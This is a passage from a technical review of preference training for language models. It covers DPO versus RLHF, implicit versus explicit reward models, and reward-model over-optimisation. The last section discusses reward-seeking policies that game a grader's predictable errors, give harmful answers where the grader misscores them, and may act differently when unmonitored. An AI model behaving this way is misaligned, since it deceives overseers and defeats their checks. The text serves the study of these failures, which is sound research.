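Swamy and colleagues prove two versions of this argument. In the first, which has no reference policy, the policy that best fits the comparisons is also the one RLHF would find by maximising the best-fitting reward plus a bonus for randomness. The second adds a reference policy, and DPO and RLHF then have the same solution. Both hold for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible answers. The proofs assume perfect optimisation, and the second also assumes that the policy network can represent the solution.

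The most important assumption is that reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards. Suppose a reward model could only give one score to all safe answers and another to all harmful ones. A policy could represent a preference for the safe explanation over the refusal, but this reward model couldn't, so the two routes might lead to different policies. The assumption looks reasonable for real systems, because developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy and change only the final layer.

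### Why it helps anyway

To test the theory, Swamy and colleagues trained models from the Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. They first ran ordinary DPO on human comparisons. They then trained a reward model on the same comparisons, from the same starting checkpoint, with one extra layer to produce the score. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. Both versions used the same algorithm and settings and differed only in their data.

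With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version had a 10 to 12 point advantage in win rate, which held as the researchers varied the number of comparisons. A round of online training with no new human labels also improved a policy already trained with DPO. The reward model had apparently learned something from the comparisons that the policy had not.

They considered five explanations and found evidence that none of them is sufficient.

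- Answers from the current policy may simply be more useful for training. But the labels on those answers come from a reward model that has seen only the original comparisons, so this doesn't explain where the improvement comes from.
- Offline training may do a poor job of keeping the policy close to its reference. But both versions used the same penalty, and in other studies an explicit KL penalty didn't fully close the gap.
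- Extra samples may make the optimisation easier, even if they add no information. But nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly changed the win rate.
- Reward models may make better use of varied data. But online training still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from a single model.
- Reward models may generalise better to unfamiliar answers. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, and this explanation gives no reason for that.

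Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. Leike and colleagues made the same assumption in 2018 when they argued for separate reward models. If simple rules take fewer examples to learn, there may be enough comparisons to identify a good reward model but too few to identify a good policy directly. Online training learns the reward model first and then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, while offline training searches among all policies.

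DPO treats the policy as a reward model, but it still has to solve the harder problem. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and each token's probability has to reflect everything that could follow it. In the cleaning example, a separate reward model can check the finished answer for gas instructions, while the policy has to assign the right probability to the first token of those instructions before any of them are written. Converting a policy into its implicit reward takes only a logarithm, but converting a reward into its optimal policy requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. The reward can therefore be much easier to learn than the policy, even though the two are equivalent in principle.

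The researchers tested two predictions of this explanation. First, a reward model much smaller than the policy should be good enough. For best-of-n selection, such a model did nearly as well as one the size of the policy, and a larger one did no better. Second, online training should stop helping when writing is as easy as judging. When the task was to write two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate by about one point at most.

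They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference summary. A judge would need to have memorised the reference summaries, and a model that had memorised them could write them out. Online training gave no improvement here either.

### Judging without being able to write

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit and explicit reward models. An explicit reward model is the ordinary kind, with an output layer that turns the network's final internal representation, a list of numbers, into a score. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss, yet several earlier studies had found the implicit kind less accurate.

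Razin and colleagues disprove one possible reason, that the implicit model has to learn to write good answers in order to recognise them. An implicit reward model can score every correct answer at least δ points above every incorrect one while the policy's chance of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 2 and β = 1, that limit is about 7.4. A policy that originally produced a correct answer once in a billion attempts could then rank correct answers above incorrect ones every time and still produce a correct answer only about seven times in a billion.

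They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, the round trips through every point of a network that Leike and colleagues had used to illustrate why checking an answer is easier than finding one. They trained both kinds of reward model, built on the language model Pythia-1B, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a valid trip as the chosen answer and an invalid one as the rejected answer. On 200 new networks, the explicit model ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly and the implicit model 99.3%. The policy behind the implicit model also generated one answer for each training and test network, and none was a valid trip.

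If a policy can judge well without writing well, a good implicit reward does not guarantee safe behaviour. Suppose the reference policy in the cleaning example were much worse and gave the refusal 20% of the time, the safe explanation 1% and the harmful answer 79%. With the same combined scores, the optimal policy would give the safe explanation 7% of the time and the harmful answer 74%, even though its implicit reward would still be exactly 2.0 higher for the safe explanation than for the harmful answer.

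Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, analyse cases like this, where a policy improves on its reference but still favours the worse answer. They conclude that DPO and RLHF have fundamentally different objectives in these cases. That seems too strong, because the 74% is RLHF's own optimum, and they accept that RLHF can favour the worse answer too. They are more convincing when they warn that DPO's training signal weakens as the policy improves on the reference, so progress can stall while the harmful answer is still more likely.

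Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report what may be a real example, from the first version of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model for Brazilian Portuguese. They ran DPO on examples that paired a good refusal with the harmful answer the model itself had given. By the end of training, the implicit reward ranked almost every training pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03. At their β of 0.1, that margin means training had raised the refusal's probability relative to the harmful answer's by a factor of roughly 30,000. The model still refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

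The test was tiny and the researchers didn't try a separate reward model, so it can't show that RLHF would have worked. Supervised training on examples of refusals did work. They used it again on the second version of the model, where DPO had also failed, and mixed in helpful answers. That version then refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests, up from about 1 to 3% before this training.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, suggest one reason for such failures. DPO's score weights every token equally, but the first few tokens a model writes largely determine the direction of its answer. A policy can learn to rank complete answers correctly through small changes spread over hundreds of later tokens, while still beginning its own answers much as before. The researchers cut both answers in each pair to the length of the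 shorter one, which gives the openings more weight. On a test of general instruction following, this raised one DPO-trained model's win rate from 12.9% to 24.7%.

A policy can get better at judging answers while getting worse at writing them. In *Ultra-DPO* (2026), a DPO policy kept improving at ranking unseen pairs of answers, but its own answers improved and then got worse, a form of over-optimisation. RLHF's answers did not decline in the same experiment. Before the decline, though, DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF at a comparable KL divergence, so a separate reward model doesn't always give better results.

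### Sensitivity to wording

If implicit reward models don't have to learn to write, their lower accuracy must have another cause. Razin and colleagues argue that these models depend too much on the particular words in an answer.

For example, suppose a user asks for help making a toxic gas, and the policy has four possible one-word answers. The training data contain one comparison, in which a rater preferred "No" to "Yes". Training that changes only the network's final layer might multiply the probability of "No" by e (about 2.72), divide the probability of "Yes" by e, and then rescale all four probabilities to sum to one.

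| Answer | Role in training | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Chosen | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Yes | Rejected | 0.30 | 0.07 | −1.40 |
| Never | Absent | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.40 |
| Sure | Absent | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.40 |

The policy agrees to help less often than before, but "Sure" is now almost twice as likely as "Yes". "Never" has become less likely, although it means much the same as the answer the rater preferred. The implicit reward gives "Never" and "Sure" the same score, so it doesn't distinguish the better answer from the worse one. Razin and colleagues prove that such ties occur for all unseen one-token answers when the rest of the network stays fixed.

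An explicit reward model can do better in the same situation. Training it on a pair raises the score of an unseen answer if the network's representation of that answer is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected one's. These representations tend to reflect meaning, so the score of "Never" should rise with that of "No".

With longer answers, the implicit reward can move in the wrong direction, because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that fit the same place in a sentence. The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on statements that a language model could agree or disagree with, always marking agreement as the preferred answer. Both kinds of model ranked the original wordings perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers and used new statements, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models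 ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have got half of them right, so the training had taught the implicit models to prefer reworded disagreement.

The experiment used only a few short, handwritten answers, which makes such a collapse more likely. Razin and colleagues also ran a more realistic comparison with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each one on 2,000 comparisons of general chat answers and tested it on new answers, GPT-4.1's paraphrases and translations of those answers, and mathematics and code. The table gives the average share of pairs ranked correctly.

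| Test | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat answers, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat answers, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat answers, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models were more accurate on every version of the chat answers, by about 11 points on both the original and paraphrased answers and by 3 to 5 points on the translated ones. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model by six to seven points, while translation reduced the explicit models' accuracy more. If sensitivity to wording causes the gap, one might expect new wording to widen it. Razin and colleagues answer that the original test answers also differ in wording from the training data, so the same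 weakness already appears there. That is plausible, but it makes these results weaker evidence for their explanation than the overall ranking suggests.

Their results are more striking for models trained on mathematics. On a different set of mathematics problems, which they class as a change of wording, the explicit models ranked 98.8% of pairs correctly and the implicit models ranked 51.5% correctly, little better than guessing.

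When the test subject differed from the training subject, the implicit models often did as well as the explicit ones or better. They were more accurate on code after both kinds of training, and on one of the two mathematics tests after training on chat. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. Until it is known, a developer can't assume that an explicit reward model will be more accurate on a type of request missing from its training data.

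### Where the two explanations conflict

Swamy et al. and Razin et al. both find that explicit reward models are more accurate than implicit ones on data like their training data, and both expect RLHF usually to produce better policies than DPO. They disagree about why explicit models are more accurate. Swamy et al. say that an implicit model has to learn something more complex, because learning its reward amounts to learning how to write. Razin et al. reject this explanation and attribute the gap to the implicit model's reliance on wording. They accept that the difficulty of writing may help explain why DPO produces weaker policies, and suggest that reliance on wording may contribute to that too.

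The Hamiltonian cycle test disproves the general claim that implicit models judge worse whenever correct answers are hard to write. It can't explain why they judge summaries worse, because both kinds of model judged cycles almost perfectly, with almost no difference between them.

Swamy and colleagues' ROUGE-L test also does little to distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that the benefit of a separate reward model will disappear. ROUGE-L rewards particular words, so an implicit model that relies on particular words has no disadvantage. The two-word summaries support Swamy and colleagues' explanation more clearly. A very short answer can still contain unfamiliar words, so reliance on wording should have continued to hurt the implicit model.

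Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, point to a third possible cause. They trained both kinds of model on comparisons with randomly flipped labels. The implicit model memorised the labels, while the explicit model did no better than guessing. An implicit model can fit noise more easily because it adjusts a probability for every word in its vocabulary at every step, whereas an explicit model only produces a single score at the end. The equivalence theorems assume that two models built from the same network can express the same set of rewards, and this result suggests that they may not.

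Zhang and colleagues also compared three ways of training a policy on the same comparisons, using a larger reward model to supply the labels and judge the results. Ordinary DPO had an average win rate of 63.3%. Three rounds of DPO on new answers ranked by an explicit reward model reached 72.7%. The third method, which takes less compute than repeated DPO, trains the policy to match the explicit model's estimated preferences on the original pairs. It reached 68.0% without any new answers. A better reward model helped even when the policy never trained on its own output, which supports the view that the form of the reward model matters.

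The advantage depends on label quality. With 45% of the labels flipped, which left them close to random, the win rate fell to 37.6% for DPO and to 11.3% for the version with a reward model. The reward model had learned the wrong preferences, and each round of training reinforced them.

### Harmful answers in other words

Safety training needs to work even when a harmful answer appears in wording that no rater saw. DPO lowers the probability of the harmful answers in its data, but according to Razin and colleagues, the same content in other words may remain almost as likely, as "Sure" did above. In RLHF, the reward model scores the policy's outputs during training, so it can penalise a new wording as soon as the policy produces it, provided the reward model detects the harm.

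The same applies to a grader at deployment. Swamy and colleagues used a DPO policy's implicit reward to choose among that policy's own summaries. This improved the summaries, but a separate reward model chose better ones.

However, the separate model wrongly ranked 31% of paraphrased pairs and more than a third of French pairs in the six-model comparison. The French pairs had English questions and French answers, so the test doesn't show how a reward model would handle a conversation entirely in French.

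Neither paper measured safety. Swamy and colleagues studied summaries, and Razin and colleagues studied general chat, mathematics and code. The results could differ for harmful answers. Some harms involve distinctive words, such as the name of a chemical, that remain after paraphrase and often after translation, and an implicit reward model might detect those well. It might detect insults and manipulation less well, because they can be completely reworded and still do the same damage.

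*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across different preferences, reports safety separately. In one comparison, a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B model used as an implicit reward model scored 55.0 on safety, while two explicit reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.4 and 71.5. The models were trained on different data, so the difference may have little to do with whether the reward is explicit.

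In a better experiment, researchers would train an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the same language model, using the same human comparisons between safe and harmful answers. They would then make two copies of the DPO policy and train each further on its own new answers, using the explicit model to rank the answers for one copy and the implicit reward for the other. If both copies also received the same amount of computation and ended at the same KL divergence from the starting model, any difference between them would come from the reward used for ranking.

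The tests would use new harmful requests in their original wording, in paraphrase and in other languages, and people would check that each rewritten answer was still harmful. The researchers could measure the judges' accuracy and the gap in reward between safe and unsafe answers in each language, a gap that *MPO* (2025) already defines for implicit rewards. People would count the policies' harmful answers and needless refusals.

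Half the requests should call for a short refusal and half for a careful explanation like S. Writing a refusal is about as easy as recognising one. If Swamy and colleagues are right, the explicit judge should therefore help little with refusals and much more with explanations. If Razin and colleagues are right, the implicit judge should do worse than the explicit judge on reworded harmful answers to both kinds of request.

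If the implicit reward judged answers as well as a separate reward model, and the policies trained with each were equally safe, developers could leave the separate model out of training. They might still want one at deployment, because the implicit reward comes from the same weights as the answers it would be checking and is likely to share the policy's mistakes.

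## What happens when a reward model is optimised too hard

Explicit and implicit reward models both make errors, so any method that selects for high scores will also favour answers whose scores are too high. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Answers that score four points above average are then, on average, only two points better than average, and error accounts for the rest. Selecting harder still improves quality in this case, but only half as fast as it raises scores.

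Optimising against a reward model can make a rare flaw common. Suppose 1% of the policy's answers contain a flaw that the reward model rates above everything else, such as an invented quotation from a safety authority. Best-of-n sampling returns a flawed answer whenever one appears among its n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 4% at n = 4, 15% at n = 16 and 47% at n = 64. If the reward model ranks all other answers perfectly, it would still rank about 98% of randomly drawn pairs correctly, so it would score very well on an ordinary accuracy test.

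Over-optimisation means pushing a reward model's score up past the point where true quality stops rising. Training can cause it as well as selection.

### Measuring the decline

To observe over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work in place of human raters, and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model's score and used the gold model to check whether the answers were improving.

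The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gain in gold reward is

- for best-of-n sampling, d × (a − b × d);
- for reinforcement learning, d × (a − b × log d).

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and training data. Roughly, a describes the early improvement and b describes how quickly errors overtake it. Some later summaries mix up the two formulas. Raheja and Pochhi, for example, apply to reinforcement learning the formula that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n.

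According to the formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain when KL divergence reaches four times its value at peak quality, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. But best-of-n approaches that point very slowly as n increases, because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If quality peaked at n = 150, the gain would not disappear until n reached about 26 million.

The best-of-n formula has unusually good support. The researchers proposed it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

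Larger reward models led to better gold scores, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This is mildly reassuring about larger policies, although the researchers tried only two sizes. They also warn that their formulas may fail for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its grader, though they did not think their own policies could.

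Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may go on rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer. If the reward model's errors were only random noise, as in the four-point example, the gold reward would keep rising with the reward model's score.

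If this explanation is right, it should help to collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds of Safe RLHF. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the gold reward. At the distance where a single run peaks, two rounds would give a 69% larger gain than one, though this is probably optimistic. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes later work in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation but helped less with each round.

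The gold-reward design measures how far a reward model departs from its labels, so it also misses harm caused by labels that don't reflect what people want. In the cleaning example, the reward model learned its labels perfectly, and training still doubled the probability of the harmful answer.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. The achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their upper limit is

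gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The share p represents how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others.

The logarithm comes from picking the best of a limited number of answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other answers to the prompt, so no method can do better than pick the best of those 2pM. In the model, true rewards are draws from a normal distribution, and the best of m draws is on average at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. Each further improvement of the same size therefore takes many more draws than the last.

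Suppose M = 300,000 and, for illustration, p = 0.001. The data then limit the gain to 3.58σ. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit by about 5%, to 3.77σ, and collecting ten times as many raises it by 17%. With the original data, a KL budget above 6.4 does not raise the limit. Best-of-n reaches that budget when n is about 1,600.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold grader. It labelled 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward that each reward model achieved.

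| Gain assumed to grow with | Variation explained (R²), 0.6-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

For the larger reward models, the proposed rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish less well between the logarithm and the square root of the logarithm. With clean labels, the difference between those two was statistically significant for the two larger models but not for the smallest. With realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, the plain logarithm fitted the smallest model slightly better.

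The rule applies when the amount of optimisation is well chosen. The researchers found the best n for each reward model by consulting the gold grader, which a developer doesn't have. Someone who optimises past the peak can end up with much less than the formula allows, and the formula doesn't predict how much less. The study also used no human preferences and trained no policies. For reinforcement learning, it reweighted existing samples to approximate the optimal policy.

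The proof also assumes that whoever picks the pairs has no information about which answers are good, so it doesn't cover a developer who searches for answers the reward model gets wrong and has people label those, as Dai and colleagues did when they attacked their own policy. A few thousand such comparisons might help more than another 300,000 ordinary ones, though Aouad and colleagues leave this approach to future work.

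### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO also suffers from over-optimisation, even though it trains no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tested each method at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

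With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its reference. Policies with a weak penalty peaked after about a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, but a quadratic in d, the shape they found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The curves therefore show that DPO over-optimises, but not that it does so in the same way as reinforcement learning.

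Ordinary training metrics did not predict the decline. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs had no discernible relationship to the quality of the policy's summaries. A developer would have to judge new answers from the policy to know when to stop training.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the DPO loss, which depends only on the answers in the comparisons. Suppose the cleaning data contain two comparisons between the refusal and the safe explanation, and a rater preferred the refusal in one and the explanation in the other. The harmful answer appears in neither. The loss is then at its minimum whenever training has changed the probabilities of the refusal and the safe explanation by the same factor.

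| Policy | R (refusal) | S (safe explanation) | H (harmful answer) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | at its minimum |
| Alternative | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.93 | at its minimum |

The loss does not favour the first policy over the second. RLHF has two protections here. It calculates the KL penalty from the policy's own answers, so the second policy would incur a penalty of 0.89β. The reward model would also score H each time the policy wrote it, although the score might be very inaccurate if the reward model was trained only on these two comparisons.

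In a small artificial task with a single comparison, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were absent from the data. This is consistent with the *Ultra-DPO* experiment, in which DPO's answers eventually got worse and RLHF's did not.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains why DPO's built-in penalty fails to prevent over-optimisation. It shows that part of the DPO loss acts like a KL penalty if the answers come from the current policy. Ordinary DPO uses answers from a fixed dataset, so this term acts like a KL penalty only while the policy stays close to its reference. Once the policy has moved away, the same term can raise the probability of answers outside the data.

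Their remedy weights each pair according to how likely the current policy is to write the pair's two answers, compared with the reference policy. They limit the weights to keep training stable. This reduced over-optimisation in their experiments, especially when the penalty was weak. However, reweighting can't supply answers that the dataset lacks, so if no comparison includes the harmful answer, the new loss still contains no direct evidence against it.

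### Keeping the policy close to its reference

The usual protection in RLHF is a KL penalty with strength β. Its effect depends heavily on how β compares with the reward model's errors. In the formula for the optimal policy, overrating an answer by three points multiplies its probability, relative to correctly scored answers, by exp(3/β), which is about 20 at β = 1 and about 403 at β = 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result that the gap in true reward between a policy trained on a flawed reward and one trained on the correct reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β.

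In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did little except stop the policy sooner. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without it, although they caution that this may depend on their settings. A developer who relies on the penalty must therefore still work out how much KL divergence to allow.

A KL penalty can also fail completely if extreme errors are common enough. Suppose a policy raises its average reward by one point by occasionally giving an answer that scores x. It has to give that answer 1/x of the time. If answers with that score originally had a probability of 1/x², then at x = 1,000 the policy must raise this from one in a million to one in a thousand, which produces a KL divergence of only about 0.006. At x = 1,000,000 the divergence is about 0.00001. The policy gains the same point of reward with almost no penalty, and if the high scores are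 errors, its answers are no better.

Such a distribution is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the original probability were e^(−x), which has a light tail, gaining the same point of reward would require a KL divergence of about 1 in both cases, so extreme errors would no longer provide the same reward for less divergence.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors always allow policies with arbitrarily high reward, a KL divergence close to zero and no improvement in true quality. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper also proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can make quality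 arbitrarily high.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models and judged that both were probably light-tailed. They also used an automated attack to search for token strings that one of the models would score highly. A policy that gave the best string 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, very little for a KL divergence of more than 13. This is encouraging for those models, but they think that real errors are probably not independent of quality, so their positive result may not apply. Their negative result is also limited, because it shows that bad policies exist but not that training would find them.

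Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. It doesn't help with the 1% flaw, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. A grader that scores flawed answers highest by a hundredth of a point causes as much harm as one that scores them highest by a million points.

### Combining several reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and trust an answer only when all of them give it a high score. Suppose five models each overrate 1% of answers, independently, and the system uses the lowest of the five scores. Only one answer in ten billion would be overrated by all five. But if all five overrate the same 1%, the ensemble is no better than one model. In an intermediate case, where all five overrate the same 0.2% of answers, the ensemble delays the failure but doesn't prevent it, since best-of-n returns one of those answers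 12% of the time at n = 64 and 87% at n = 1,024.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests ensembles of reward models using a gold-reward design like that of Gao and colleagues. Best-of-n showed no over-optimisation when the ensemble used its lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. Averaging the scores was less reliable, and failed when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, the first two methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

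In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five language models whose pretraining differed only in random seed. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. Training a policy against one of them increased the disagreement.

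Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked better than ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, because models with the same pretraining tend to overrate the same answers. Both kinds of ensemble beat single models. But even separately pretrained models shared some errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts. All the reward models had learned from the same human judgements, so they may well have learned the same shortcuts. Labels from a gold grader lack the raters' quirks, which may be why the earlier study was more encouraging.

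Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble of reward models grows, independent errors that average to zero cancel out, and the trained policy approaches one trained on the correct reward. They also prove that any error the models share remains, however many models the developer adds.

Developers can test a separate judge before training a policy, but these results also weaken that argument for having one, because Eisenstein's 25 reward models passed the same test and then behaved differently under optimisation. Wang and colleagues describe graders that reasoned in writing before giving a score and did better on validation data than graders that didn't. This advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers used the graders to train policies. A useful test of a judge therefore has to include answers optimised against it.

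### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A developer can also lower the scores of answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model. Researchers call this pessimism because it treats unreliable scores as if they were too high. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the policy. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward and picks the answer with the highest remaining score.

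The method was tested with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on sets of reasoning problems. The network had been trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while BIG-Bench Hard covers quite different subjects. The figures show the percentage of correct answers at n = 512.

| How the system chose | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 1.7% |
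| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% at a smaller n, so the penalty prevented the decline and added a small gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model harmed performance so much that the system worked best when it selected the most familiar answer without using the reward. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the penalty demoted a wrong answer that also lacked the required format.

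Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety but did not test it there. The cleaning example gives a reason for doubt. The reference policy writes the harmful answer 30% of the time, so a network trained on that policy's answers would treat it as familiar and give it little or no penalty, while a careful answer that the policy rarely writes would lose points. Pessimism protects against strange answers that the grader scores too highly, but preventing ordinary harmful answers requires a grader that can detect harm.

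### Which arrangement applies more pressure

For a given KL divergence, best-of-n raises the score more than training does. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward that any method could reach at each KL divergence, for one safety task and one summarisation task. Best-of-n came close to this limit on both tasks. PPO, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt) fell well short.

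Reinforcement learning can optimise much further than best-of-n, though. At n = 64, best-of-n can make a rare flaw at most 64 times as common. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no penalty. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n, so the extra optimisation isn't all bad.

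The methods also differ in what they put under optimisation pressure. Ordinary RLHF puts it on the reward model used in training, best-of-n sampling on the grader used at deployment, and DPO on the preference comparisons, particularly on what they leave out. If a developer discovers that an error is being exploited, only best-of-n lets them respond without retraining the policy, by reducing n or replacing the grader.

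A system that trains a policy with a reward model and then uses the same model to choose among the policy's answers optimises against that model twice. Suppose training has taught the policy to imitate best-of-4, so that the 1% flaw now appears in 4% of its answers. Choosing the best of four with the same reward model raises that to 15%. If the developer instead chooses with a reward model that ranks flawed answers last, the system returns a flawed answer only when all four samples are flawed, about twice in a million attempts. But the second reward model must not share the first one's mistake, and Eisenstein's results suggest that separate pretraining alone won't ensure this if both models learn from the same human comparisons.

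## Whether the policy learns safety or learns to satisfy its grader

Over-optimisation can happen even if the policy has no information about its grader, but some current models reason in writing about how a grader will score their work. A policy that behaves safely only because it predicts that a grader will reward safety may stop doing so when the grader makes a mistake, or when the policy infers that nothing is checking its behaviour.

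### Why good behaviour can't settle the question

A model is reward-seeking when it chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model or a test used in training, or a monitor at deployment. Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which means scoring highly without doing what the developers intended. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each without the other. A game-playing program that steers its boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it has no concept of a reward. A coding model is reward-seeking if it refrains from faking its test results because a grader would probably notice, even though it does what its developers wanted.

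Suppose training uses the combined scores for the cleaning answers from Safe RLHF, which were 1 for the refusal, 3 for the safe explanation and 1 for the harmful answer. One policy gives the safe explanation because it avoids helping people hurt each other, while another gives it because it predicts the highest score. Both policies write the same answers and earn the same rewards, so training doesn't favour either. A developer can't tell which policy wrote the answers, however many of them they read.

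If the grader makes errors that the policy can predict, training favours the reward-seeker. Christiano raised this objection to Turner's view that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal. Suppose that on 1% of prompts the grader mistakenly gives the harmful answer a score of 5. The reward-seeking policy gives the harmful answer on those prompts and averages 3.02, while a policy that has learned safety averages 3.00. A developer who checks 100 random answers from each has a 37% chance of seeing no difference between the two policies.

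The usual remedy for a policy that has learned the wrong rule may not work on one that seeks reward. That remedy is to add training examples in which the right and wrong rules lead to different behaviour. If the developer corrects the grader on the prompts where it was wrong, a reward-seeking policy can learn the new scores and keep seeking reward.

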